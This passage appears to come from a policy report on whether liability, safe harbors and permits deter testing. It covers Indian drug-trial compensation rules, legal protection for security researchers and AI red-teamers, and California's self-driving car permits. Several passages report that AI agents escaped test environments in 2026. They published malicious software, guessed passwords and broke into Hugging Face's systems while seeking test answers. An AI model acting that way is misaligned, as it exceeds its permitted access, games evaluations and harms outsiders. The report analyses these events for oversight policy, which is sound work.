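Trial approvals fell by 71% in the year the compensation rules took effect. But they had already fallen by almost half in 2011, after a scandal over a vaccine study and the creation of new committees to review applications. By November 2012, the government was making compensation for trial-related injuries a condition of every approval. The 2013 rules therefore broadened an existing duty and made it more formal.

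The approval process also had problems. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta (2016), in *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India*, report that some committees had not met for more than a year, and that the absence of one or two members could delay a decision. In September 2013, the Supreme Court halted trials of new drugs until the government had a better system for monitoring them. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that 162 approved trials were put on hold. New applications had to pass three committees.

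Applications reflect what sponsors wanted to do better than approvals, and they fell by 57% in 2013. The regulator also granted fewer approvals per application, 35 per 100 compared with 53 in 2012. At the 2012 rate, it would have approved about 109 trials instead of 73, which suggests that about four-fifths of the fall in approvals came from sponsors applying less often. This is a rough estimate because some approvals were for applications made in earlier years. Sponsors may have applied less because they expected long delays or further intervention by the court, rather than because they feared paying compensation.

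The strongest evidence that the compensation rules mattered is that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped enrolling patients in some of its Indian trials before the Supreme Court's halt. FDAnews' *NIH Halts Clinical Trials in India, Cites Uncertainty Over Compensation Rules* (2013) reports that NIH and some of the researchers it funded blamed uncertainty about the new requirements. India's health minister said 35 trials were suspended (BioSpectrum India, 2013), while The Pharmaceutical Journal reported 40. NIH confirmed only that some trials had stopped enrolling and others had been postponed, according to BioCentury's *NIH confirms some clinical trials halted in India*. NIH does not let local investigators charge insurance directly to their grants, even where local law requires it, so its own policy may have made the Indian rules harder to accept.

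*The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)* describes a trial of a combination pill against heart disease. Enrollment in India fell by 72%, from 375 people in the first half of 2013 to 106 in the first half of 2015, while in the Philippines it fell by at most 32% and recovered sooner. Five of the 22 Indian sites closed, partly because of the new regulations. But India had also begun to require video recordings of patients giving consent and to limit how many trials each investigator could run, so the study cannot separate the effects of these rules from those of the duty to compensate. Indian enrollment also peaked in the six months when the compensation rules took effect, although investigators may have needed time to react.

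In December 2014, the government narrowed sponsors' liability. Sponsors now had to pay for a drug's failure to work, or for the use of a placebo, only if a patient had not received available standard care that the protocol required. They could stop providing free medical care once it was clear that the trial had not caused the injury.

Approvals rose from 73 to 198 in 2014, even though the broader compensation rules still applied for almost the whole year. The breadth of those rules was therefore probably not the main reason approvals had been low. Applications rose only slightly, from 207 to 230, so the regulator was mostly clearing its backlog. Approvals then seem to have fallen again in 2015, after the rules were narrowed, before rising to 213 in 2017. The Hindu gives much lower totals, but they also show a recovery between 2013 and 2017.

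Sponsors still had to pay for injuries that their trials caused, even if they had been careful. The recovery therefore suggests that this no-fault liability did not keep most sponsors away, although approvals never returned to their 2010 level. A broad and unpredictable duty to compensate patients whom the trial had not harmed probably deterred some sponsors in 2013 and 2014, but the numbers do not show how many.

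India replaced its trial regulations again in March 2019, and the regulator approved 111 trials in the first half of that year. The compensation rules remained controversial. A draft published in 2018 would have made sponsors pay interim compensation in some cases, based on an ethics committee's first assessment of what caused the harm. Citeline's *Patient Safety First But India’s ‘Interim Compensation’ Trial Rule May Spook Sponsors* warned that this might deter sponsors.

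It is harder to tell whether liability made trials safer. *Phase III Trials in India* compared late-stage trials registered in two periods and found that the share assigning patients to treatments at random rose from 88.7% to 94.8%. Randomization makes results more reliable but does not protect patients from injury, and the increase may have come from stricter review instead of liability.

### Participants and outsiders

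Sponsors that left India could run their trials elsewhere. The drug company Biocon moved a late-stage trial to Europe, and two Indian research contractors moved to other Asian countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. The world therefore lost less testing than the fall in Indian approvals suggests. Drug companies had a strong reason to move trials instead of abandoning them, because they generally cannot sell a new drug without trial evidence. An AI developer can usually release a model without a live trial, so it might be more likely than a drug company to give up testing under the same liability.

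Trial participants are also easier to compensate than outsiders harmed by an AI test. The sponsor knows who they are, and doctors examine them during the trial. In India, investigators must report a serious injury or illness within 24 hours, and an independent committee investigates deaths and permanent disabilities, according to *Issues, challenges, and the way forward in conducting clinical trials among neonates*. Outsiders may never learn that an agent broke into their computers. AI tests are also harder to insure. A trial sponsor decides how many people to enroll, so an insurer can estimate the largest possible loss, but an agent that escapes could reach any number of outsiders.

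The cause of an injury may be easier to establish in a well-logged AI test than in a cancer trial, where either the drug or the cancer may have killed the patient.

Participants have also agreed to take part after hearing about the risks, and the British guidelines treat this as a reason to pay some patients less. That reason does not apply to outsiders.

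## Whether legal protection for security researchers produced more testing

Sponsors of clinical trials had to adjust to a new duty to pay. Over roughly the past decade, by contrast, companies and governments have promised not to sue or prosecute many of the people who look for security flaws in software. If fear of the law had been preventing many tests, those promises should have led to more testing.

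### What researchers feared

Much security research is done without permission from the product's maker. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues say in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017) that independent researchers find the vast majority of critical flaws. But these researchers can break several laws through their work even if they mean no harm.

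The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorization. A researcher who suspects that a website lets customers see each other's records may commit a crime by checking.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, and researchers often have to bypass such locks to inspect a product's code. The copyright owner can then sue for damages and a court order to stop. In 2001, a group of Princeton researchers withdrew an accepted paper because of a threat of legal action under this law.

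Contracts may worry researchers even more. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents. A summary by Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, reports that the interviewees cited contracts far more often than any other area of law, because terms of service may forbid people to study a product or publish what they find. One participant pointed out that real attackers ignore the terms of service. A researcher who obeys them may therefore miss attacks that a real attacker would try.

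Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, write that these long-standing risks are now better understood and "in some respects considerably improved". They focus on a newer worry, that a researcher who deceives a company, for instance by opening accounts under false names, could face a fraud claim.

### How often fear stopped a test

Three surveys have tried to measure the chilling effect, and none had a random sample.

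*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, published in 2016 by a working group convened by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, drew on 414 responses from researchers. When asked why they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw, 60% cited the threat of legal action. That figure concerns reporting, which comes after the testing is done. Most researchers still reported flaws despite the threat, with 92% saying they generally coordinated with the company or an intermediary and only 4% saying they typically kept their discoveries to themselves.

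Gamero-Garrido and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on testing. They first had four established researchers ask 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Fifteen agreed, five refused, 39 never answered, and 16 exchanges ended without a decision. Of the companies that agreed, 13 attached conditions, and four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published. Excluding unclear cases, academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Three other researchers had been willing to take part but withdrew, and two of them feared retribution from the companies.

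A company that doesn't answer won't necessarily sue, and many of the 39 might have tolerated a test. But a researcher who insisted on permission first would usually have had to give up the test.

The same study then invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 completed it. Of these, 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them decide against studying a particular target. Respondents strongly agreed 1.5 times as often for legal concerns as for more mundane reasons, such as a lack of data or time. Of the respondents, 22% had received legal threats, two had been sued, and one had withheld a vulnerability for a decade.

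People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. If none of the people who ignored the invitation had ever avoided a target for legal reasons, only about 3% of everyone invited would have done so. The sample could also be biased the other way, because people who had quit security research because of legal threats were probably no longer on the mailing lists.

For *Under Pressure* (2026), Doe and Whittaker surveyed 90 researchers and 22 journalists. Just over half of the researchers had received a legal threat, but 63% of the people threatened did not retract or change their work. Some of those who did were acting on the wishes of an employer that wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of all respondents, although that figure includes fear of threats from criminals. The survey does not show that legal threats have become more common since 2017,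 because Doe and Whittaker advertised it as a survey about threats, which may have attracted people who had received them.

Some of the missing reports are about flaws that researchers found but were afraid to disclose. Researchers described such flaws to Park and Thomas in interviews, along with projects they had abandoned. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, reports that three participants had been offered "life-changing money" for the flaws they were holding and for their silence. The public got no benefit from the testing that found these flaws. Park and Thomas recruited people who had experienced legal risk, so their study can't show how common any of this is.

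Legal risk clearly stops some tests and hides the results of others. How much testing it prevents is anyone's guess.

### How the protections work

The simplest protection is a promise from the company. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company says what researchers may test and how they should report what they find, and it may add a safe harbor for those who follow the rules. A bug bounty also pays researchers. In the NTIA survey, only 15% of researchers expected payment for disclosing a flaw, while 70% expected the company to keep them informed. Companies with a public disclosure policy were more likely to give Gamero-Garrido and colleagues permission to test, but the difference could have been due to chance.

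Copyright law separately allows the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but it does not affect claims under other laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had objected that there was very little evidence that the ban was stopping researchers. Its objection helped prompt the study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues. Some of the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed said the exemption did not always remove their worries.

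The US Justice Department's 2022 policy came out of months of weekly calls between officials and researchers, according to *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* (2026), an account of a talk by Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit. The policy is in the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, part of the manual for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors should decline a case under the policy if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research, and they must consult specialists before bringing any charge. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough for a charge. But if a company sends a researcher a clear letter demanding that the access stop, the department will treat any further access as unauthorized.

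The policy creates no right that a researcher could enforce in court, and a later administration could rewrite it.

Belgian law allows anyone acting without fraudulent or malicious intent to look for flaws in systems located in the country, generally without asking the owner first, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. A researcher who finds a flaw must notify both the owner and the Centre within 24 hours, send a full description within 72 hours, and get the Centre's agreement before publishing the details. A few organizations, including the police, the defense ministry and the main nuclear sites, must agree in writing before anyone tests their systems. Researchers who meet all the conditions get some protection under both criminal and civil law, but only in Belgium. The Centre reviews whether they complied, and the judicial authorities make the final decision.

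Portugal followed with a decree that took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The decree exempts good-faith researchers from punishment under the country's cybercrime law if they use proportionate methods and act only to find vulnerabilities. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* describes a ban on seeking "improper" financial gain, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* says researchers must not act for economic advantage. Under the second, stricter description, a company that tests other people's systems to improve its own product might not qualify.

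### Whether testing increased

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these protections led to more testing, partly because nobody counts the tests. A security researcher can start at home without telling anyone, and a test that finds nothing may leave no public trace. Drug trials are easier to count because a company has to apply before it runs one, so India's government could say how many applications it received each year.

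According to Belga News Agency's *Ethical hackers expose record number of public service vulnerabilities* (2025), participants in an annual Belgian government hacking competition found 96 flaws in 2025, up from 84 in 2024. But there is no comparable figure from before Belgium's law. The 71 participants were also invited to test selected federal systems, so they probably didn't need the law's protection.

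Even a good count of reported flaws would be hard to interpret, because reports could rise steeply in a country that had not changed its laws. Bug bounties pay people to look for flaws, and AI has made looking much easier. *Above the Parapets* mentions that Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects.

Researchers' accounts give some indirect evidence. Park and Thomas conducted their interviews between November 2024 and January 2026, at least two years after the Justice Department's policy, and many participants were still afraid. Pisaniello and colleagues explain that researchers were unsure whether recent improvements would last, since many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. However, some of the incidents researchers described were decades old, so the interviews are a poor measure of how much the policy helped.

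The policy may have addressed a smaller problem than the one researchers faced. When the Department of Justice published the policy, it said it had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". If that is true, the policy mostly confirmed what prosecutors were already doing. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the policy has no effect on civil claims, so companies can still sue for breach of contract, the risk that researchers in the interviews mentioned most. A law like Belgium's, which covers both civil and criminal liability, seems more likely to change what researchers do, but this is a guess until someone collects the data.

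### Safe harbors for AI research

Independent researchers who test AI models also risk losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a technical safe harbor in 2024, alongside the legal one. Developers would let universities or nonprofits choose which researchers get protected accounts, or would give suspended researchers an explanation and a way to appeal.

The proposal argues that fear of suspension affects which tests researchers choose as well as how many they run. A researcher might study mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more disturbing images. Many researchers also wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the proposal's 23 authors and their colleagues, so it is weaker than even the surveys of security researchers.

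*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) lists more than a dozen studies in which outside researchers found ways around models' safeguards, so the terms of service had clearly not stopped this kind of work. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in the paper that much of this research comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That is plausible, but they don't say how many tests go undone as a result.

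In 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote that few had kept this promise. Some rewarded people for finding security flaws, but few offered concrete protection for research into other kinds of unsafe behavior. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for such protection. Several companies said they would not change their policies until the government required it.

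Klyman and colleagues also asked the Copyright Office for an exemption covering research on AI bias, trustworthiness and safety. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request, but the office declined to recommend an exemption in October 2024. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from developers' control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change. Klyman and colleagues had conceded that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

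Bailey, who looked into the question before leaving the Justice Department, considers it unclear whether that act covers attacks on AI models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and it is hard to say that someone who types a prompt into a system built to take prompts has accessed a computer without authorization.

In 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, tried to reduce this uncertainty with a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it authorizes good-faith testing of its AI systems and agrees to protect the testers from legal action, but the promise doesn't cover testing of other companies' systems. In MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, the analyst Rob Enderle says the older promises fit AI badly because they assume that a flaw is a software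 bug, whereas a tester of AI may be looking for bias or a way past a safety feature.

Enderle also thought that security firms using the framework would avoid much of the liability if something went wrong. That overstates the protection, because a developer's promise does not bind anyone else harmed by the test.

### Tests that create illegal images

The law on child sexual abuse images blocks one kind of AI test almost completely. A developer of an image generator needs to know whether users could get it to produce such images. The obvious way to find out is to try, but a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image.

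American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones indistinguishable from photographs, and a safety purpose is not a defense. The law provides a narrow defense for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This might help a person who came across an image by accident, but relying on it for a testing program would be reckless. A company's safe harbor doesn't protect testers from prosecution, because a company can't waive a criminal law.

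Developers can partly work around the ban. They can check separately whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. If it produces both, they can infer that it could probably combine them. They can also remove suspect material from the training data. But neither method shows whether a determined user can get past the finished product's safeguards.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would allow the real test. Ministers could authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to try to generate such images under strict conditions. Choosing the testers in advance makes sense here because offenders could easily abuse a general defense for anyone claiming to do research.

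This example supports the view that legal risk can stop a useful test, but it is a poor guide to what strict liability for damages would do. Under strict liability, a developer pays only if its test hurts someone, so it can decide that the test is worth the money. It has no such option under a criminal ban, because paying doesn't make the test legal, however carefully the developer stores the images and however useful the results would be.

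### Damage to people who did not agree to the test

Almost all of these protections cover researchers for accessing systems or breaking rules. They offer much less to a researcher whose test causes damage.

| Protection | What it blocks | If the test damages someone's system |
|---|---|---|
| Company safe harbor | Legal action by that company | Other victims can still sue |
| Copyright exemption | Claims for bypassing digital locks | It has no effect on claims for the damage |
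| US charging policy | Federal hacking charges | Victims can still sue, and prosecutors may doubt that the research was in good faith |
| Belgian law | Some criminal and civil liability in Belgium | The researcher may lose the protection if the damage was foreseeable |
| Portuguese law | Punishment under the cybercrime law | The researcher may lose the protection if the methods were disproportionate |

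The Justice Department counts research as good-faith only if it is "carried out in a manner designed to avoid any harm". One company that gave Gamero-Garrido and colleagues permission told them to target only their own accounts and never to disrupt the service for other users. In Belgium, researchers must stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and not use it to go further into the system. The Centre's examples of actions that may be disproportionate include installing malicious software, stealing or repeatedly guessing passwords, and causing reasonably foreseeable damage.

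The AI agents that escaped in 2026 did several of these things. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and Gemini guessed passwords. OpenAI's agents went much further into Hugging Face's systems than they needed to prove that there was a flaw. The developers also weren't trying to find flaws in those companies' systems. The American definition of good-faith research requires that the results be used mainly to make the kind of system being studied safer, and OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test. OpenAI might still avoid federal charges, because the Justice Department won't charge unauthorized access unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized.

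The protections for security research offer little support for giving AI developers immunity from claims for testing harm. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". That was reasonable for typing hostile prompts into a chatbot, since a reply that only the researcher sees rarely injures anyone. Outsiders lose little under a safe harbor for that work, but they could lose more under one that covers tests of agents that can act on the internet.

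Under Belgian law, a company that never agreed to a test may spend money investigating an intrusion before it learns that the intruder meant well, and it may have no claim against a researcher who followed the rules. The requirement to notify the system's owner within 24 hours keeps that cost down. An AI developer could meet a 24-hour deadline only if it was watching its agents closely. Anthropic could not have met one, because it discovered its agents' break-ins by searching old test runs.

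## What permits and compulsory insurance did for self-driving car trials

A company that tests a self-driving car on a public road deliberately exposes pedestrians and other drivers to software mistakes that can kill them. California allows these trials only if the company has a permit and proves it can pay for accidents, and the state publishes how many miles the companies drive.

### How California's permit works

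California's rules for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and can take over at any moment, took effect in September 2014. Rules for testing without a safety driver followed in April 2018, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) runs the permit system and thoroughly revised it in April 2026.

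A company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages for injuries, deaths and damaged property. The revised rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* let it do this with an insurance policy, a bond or a certificate of self-insurance. A large company can easily get the certificate. The 2024 text, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, requires audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years.

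This requirement doesn't make anyone strictly liable. An injured pedestrian still has to win a judgment or negotiate a settlement, and the $5 million only ensures that some money is available to collect. The insurance that sponsors buy for drug trials often goes further and pays without proof of fault. California's rule is therefore a test of what happens when a government deals with testers who couldn't otherwise pay a judgment, and it provides little evidence about strict liability.

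The permit also controls how a company tests. Before going on public roads, the company must test its cars in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads as closely as practicable. It must then test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the minimum distance for each phase at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

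Safety drivers must have held a valid license for three years, with a nearly clean driving record and no conviction for drunk driving in the past ten years. The company has to train them in defensive driving and in the limits of its software. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a trained person who watches each connected test and can stop it. This is feasible for ten agents but much harder for the 10,000 that OpenAI launched.

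Each car must store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company has to keep the data for three years. The company sends the DMV the same crash reports it must file with the federal government, along with monthly reports of system failures. The permit is cheap, at $3,600 for an application covering ten cars, and lasts two years.

If a company's tests pose an unreasonable risk, the DMV can suspend or revoke its permit, normally after 15 days' notice but immediately if the danger is imminent. It can also suspend the permit if the company doesn't answer its questions on time. Since April, the DMV has also had explicit authority to restrict how many cars a company runs, at what hours, in what weather and on what types of road.

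California's DMV used its authority over permits to ban Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless tests. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that the company responded by stopping freeway rides in every market, including those outside California. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo can keep training its cars on other streets, and the order does not seem to affect freeway tests with a safety driver.

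### Whether compulsory insurance reduced testing

The number of miles that companies tested in California grew greatly under the $5 million requirement. The table covers reporting years that end on November 30. Most of the early figures come from CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) and *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021). The later ones come from Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone* and the California DMV's announcements *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026).

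| Year | Test miles | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 500,000 | – |
| 2018 | over 2 million | 48 filed reports |
| 2019 | about 2.8 million | 66 had permits |
| 2020 | nearly 2 million | 63 filed reports |
| 2021 | about 4 million | – |
| 2022 | 5.7 million | 43 had safety-driver permits |
| 2023 | 9.1 million | 38 had safety-driver permits |
| 2024 | 4.5 million | 31 had safety-driver permits |
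| 2025 | over 9 million | – |

The insurance requirement can't explain the swings in this table, because the amount stayed at $5 million throughout. The fall in 2020 coincided with the pandemic. In 2024, driverless test miles fell by 83%, from about 3.3 million to 550,000, which accounts for about three-fifths of the total decline. One of the main companies, Cruise, had lost its driverless permits in October 2023. Another cause is that the DMV counts only test miles, so a company's miles drop out of the count when it moves its cars from testing to commercial service.

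The number of companies with permits halved between early 2020 and early 2025. Some small companies may have found the insurance too expensive, but inflation was reducing the requirement's real value during those years, so it is unlikely to explain why so many left. The number of permits is also a poor guide to how much testing takes place, since 20 permit holders did none on public roads in the 2024 reporting year.

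These figures cannot show how much testing California would have had without the insurance requirement, since it applied from the first permit. They do show that compulsory insurance does not make live trials impractical. However, car insurers had a century of data on what it costs when a car hits someone, and insurers of AI tests have no such record.

Outright bans had a much more obvious effect. Until April 2026, California did not allow tests of self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the ban had kept two truck developers, Aurora and Kodiak, from testing in their home state for years. Both had permits by mid-August, even though the same $5 million requirement applied to them, and Kodiak was already driving a handful of trucks around Mountain View. The Teamsters union has asked a court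 to repeal the new rules, arguing that the DMV did not properly weigh the risk to other road users.

California also counts some testing done in other states. A truck developer must complete 500,000 test miles before it can test without a driver, and it may drive up to 400,000 of them outside California if it gives the DMV the reports that California would have required.

### Uber's move to Arizona

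In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars did not count as autonomous because a person was monitoring them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them.

Arizona required no special permit for tests with a safety driver and no reports of how often the driver took over. On March 1, 2018, Ducey also allowed tests with nobody in the car if the company stated in writing that it met certain conditions. Uber's move shows that a permit requirement can push testing to a more lenient state. The insurance requirement was probably not the reason, since investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion and it obtained a California permit a few months after moving.

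On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Fortune (2018) reported that 1.3 seconds before the impact, the system determined that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". It relied on the safety driver to step in, but the system was not designed to alert her.

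The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. The board also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and doing too little about complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". It found two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona didn't oversee testing sufficiently.

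Uber had switched off Volvo's own braking system, which might have saved Herzberg. When Volvo simulated the crash with the system active, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). This evidence would have helped Herzberg's family in a negligence case, but Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

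In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 another prosecutor charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez was responsible for watching the road, but she had not decided to disable Volvo's brakes or to send drivers out alone. Prosecuting her may have made other safety drivers more attentive, but it gave companies little reason to design safer tests.

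Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash, and Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. In May it closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people. When it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it used two employees per car, left the automatic braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour. Two years later it sold its self-driving division to Aurora. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their road tests after Herzberg's death, but Waymo continued. Industry-wide testing in California quadrupled in the reporting year that included the crash.

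California's system might not have prevented this death. It required trained safety drivers, but it gave the DMV no way to notice that one was looking at a phone. Uber also held a California permit on the day of the crash, so the DMV had approved the company without detecting the weaknesses that the NTSB later found. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the governance of Uber's project as lax.

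One of the NTSB's six recommendations was that federal regulators should require companies to submit their own safety assessments before testing on public roads, and then check whether the plans had adequate safeguards (FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*). California's safety case, introduced eight years after Herzberg's death, is similar.

### What cost Cruise its permit

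On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day. The department says they showed it a video that ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging only from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full recording to officials but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they expected officials to see it in the video.

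Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash. On October 24, after obtaining the full video, the DMV suspended the permits for commercial service and driverless tests. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. These reasons are hard to separate because the missing part of the video also showed the car's most dangerous behavior. But the timing suggests that the DMV would not have suspended the permits over the initial collision alone, which another driver had caused.

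The later penalties, which came to about $2.1 million, were all for what Cruise had failed to tell officials. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately from the DMV, fined it $112,500. Federal highway safety regulators imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

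Cruise also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports, well above the $5 million minimum for insurance in California. General Motors could afford it, but a small company with only the required insurance might have left her with less than half that amount.

Both amounts are small compared with what Cruise lost by being unable to operate. It withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Competition and high costs also contributed to that decision.

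The threat of losing a testing permit can counteract a company's fear that its records will hurt it in court. A lawyer who thinks only about damages may advise the company to volunteer as little as possible, but that advice becomes much riskier if silence can also end the company's right to test. Google did not face this risk when it delayed confirming its model's break-ins, because it had no testing permit to lose.

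### Why counting disengagements can weaken a test

Until 2026, California's permit holders also had to report every disengagement, meaning each time control passed from the software to the safety driver. This could happen because the technology had failed or because the driver felt unsafe. Journalists ranked companies every year by miles driven per disengagement, even though the DMV warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

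The number of disengagements a company reports depends heavily on where it drives. Suppose a car's software needs a human to take over once every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 1,000 miles downtown. A company that drives 100,000 miles, half of them downtown, will report about 53 disengagements. If it cuts downtown driving to a tenth of its miles, it will report about 15. The company will appear to have improved by more than two-thirds although its software is no better, and its engineers will have 38 fewer failures to learn from.

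A company can also improve its score by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. That is worse for outsiders than choosing easy roads, because the safety driver is their main protection.

Nobody seems to have measured how much either of these happened. Cruise and Waymo both tested heavily in the crowded streets of San Francisco because they wanted to sell rides there, even though their scores were bound to suffer. A commercial reason to master difficult roads can outweigh concern about a bad statistic. The temptation to protect its score is probably greater for a start-up whose investors have little else to judge it by.

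The California DMV has now abandoned disengagement reports, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine or cautious takeovers. Companies with safety drivers must instead report takeovers that respond to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. Purely precautionary takeovers no longer count, so a driver can take over early without adding to the company's reported total.

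The change also gives companies more discretion, because they have to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. The self-driving industry asked for the change, which is a reason to watch how companies classify borderline cases. Testing on easy roads will still produce fewer failures. The reports must include each failure's coordinates, but outsiders can't use these to correct for difficult streets unless they also know how many miles the company drove on them.

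The DMV is also collecting data on hard braking, which sensors can measure without human judgment. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. But sometimes a car ought to brake hard, and a company that wanted a low count might make its cars do so less often. Uber's wish to avoid erratic braking contributed to the crash in Tempe.

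AI developers could face the same problem if a regulator published how often each model failed its red-team tests, because the developer with the most inventive testers would look worst. A count of escapes from sealed test environments would be more useful, since an escape endangers outsiders whatever the test was meant to find, but it would also reward developers for not checking their logs.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

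The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest equivalents for AI in general. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a public authority supervises developers as they build and test systems under an agreed plan, which can include real-world tests.

A developer in a regulatory sandbox remains liable for any damage that its experiments do to outsiders. But authorities will not fine it for breaking the act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The state gives up only its own penalties, so victims can still claim compensation and the developer still has a reason to take care. California's permit offers no comparable reward, because a company needs it simply to be on the road.

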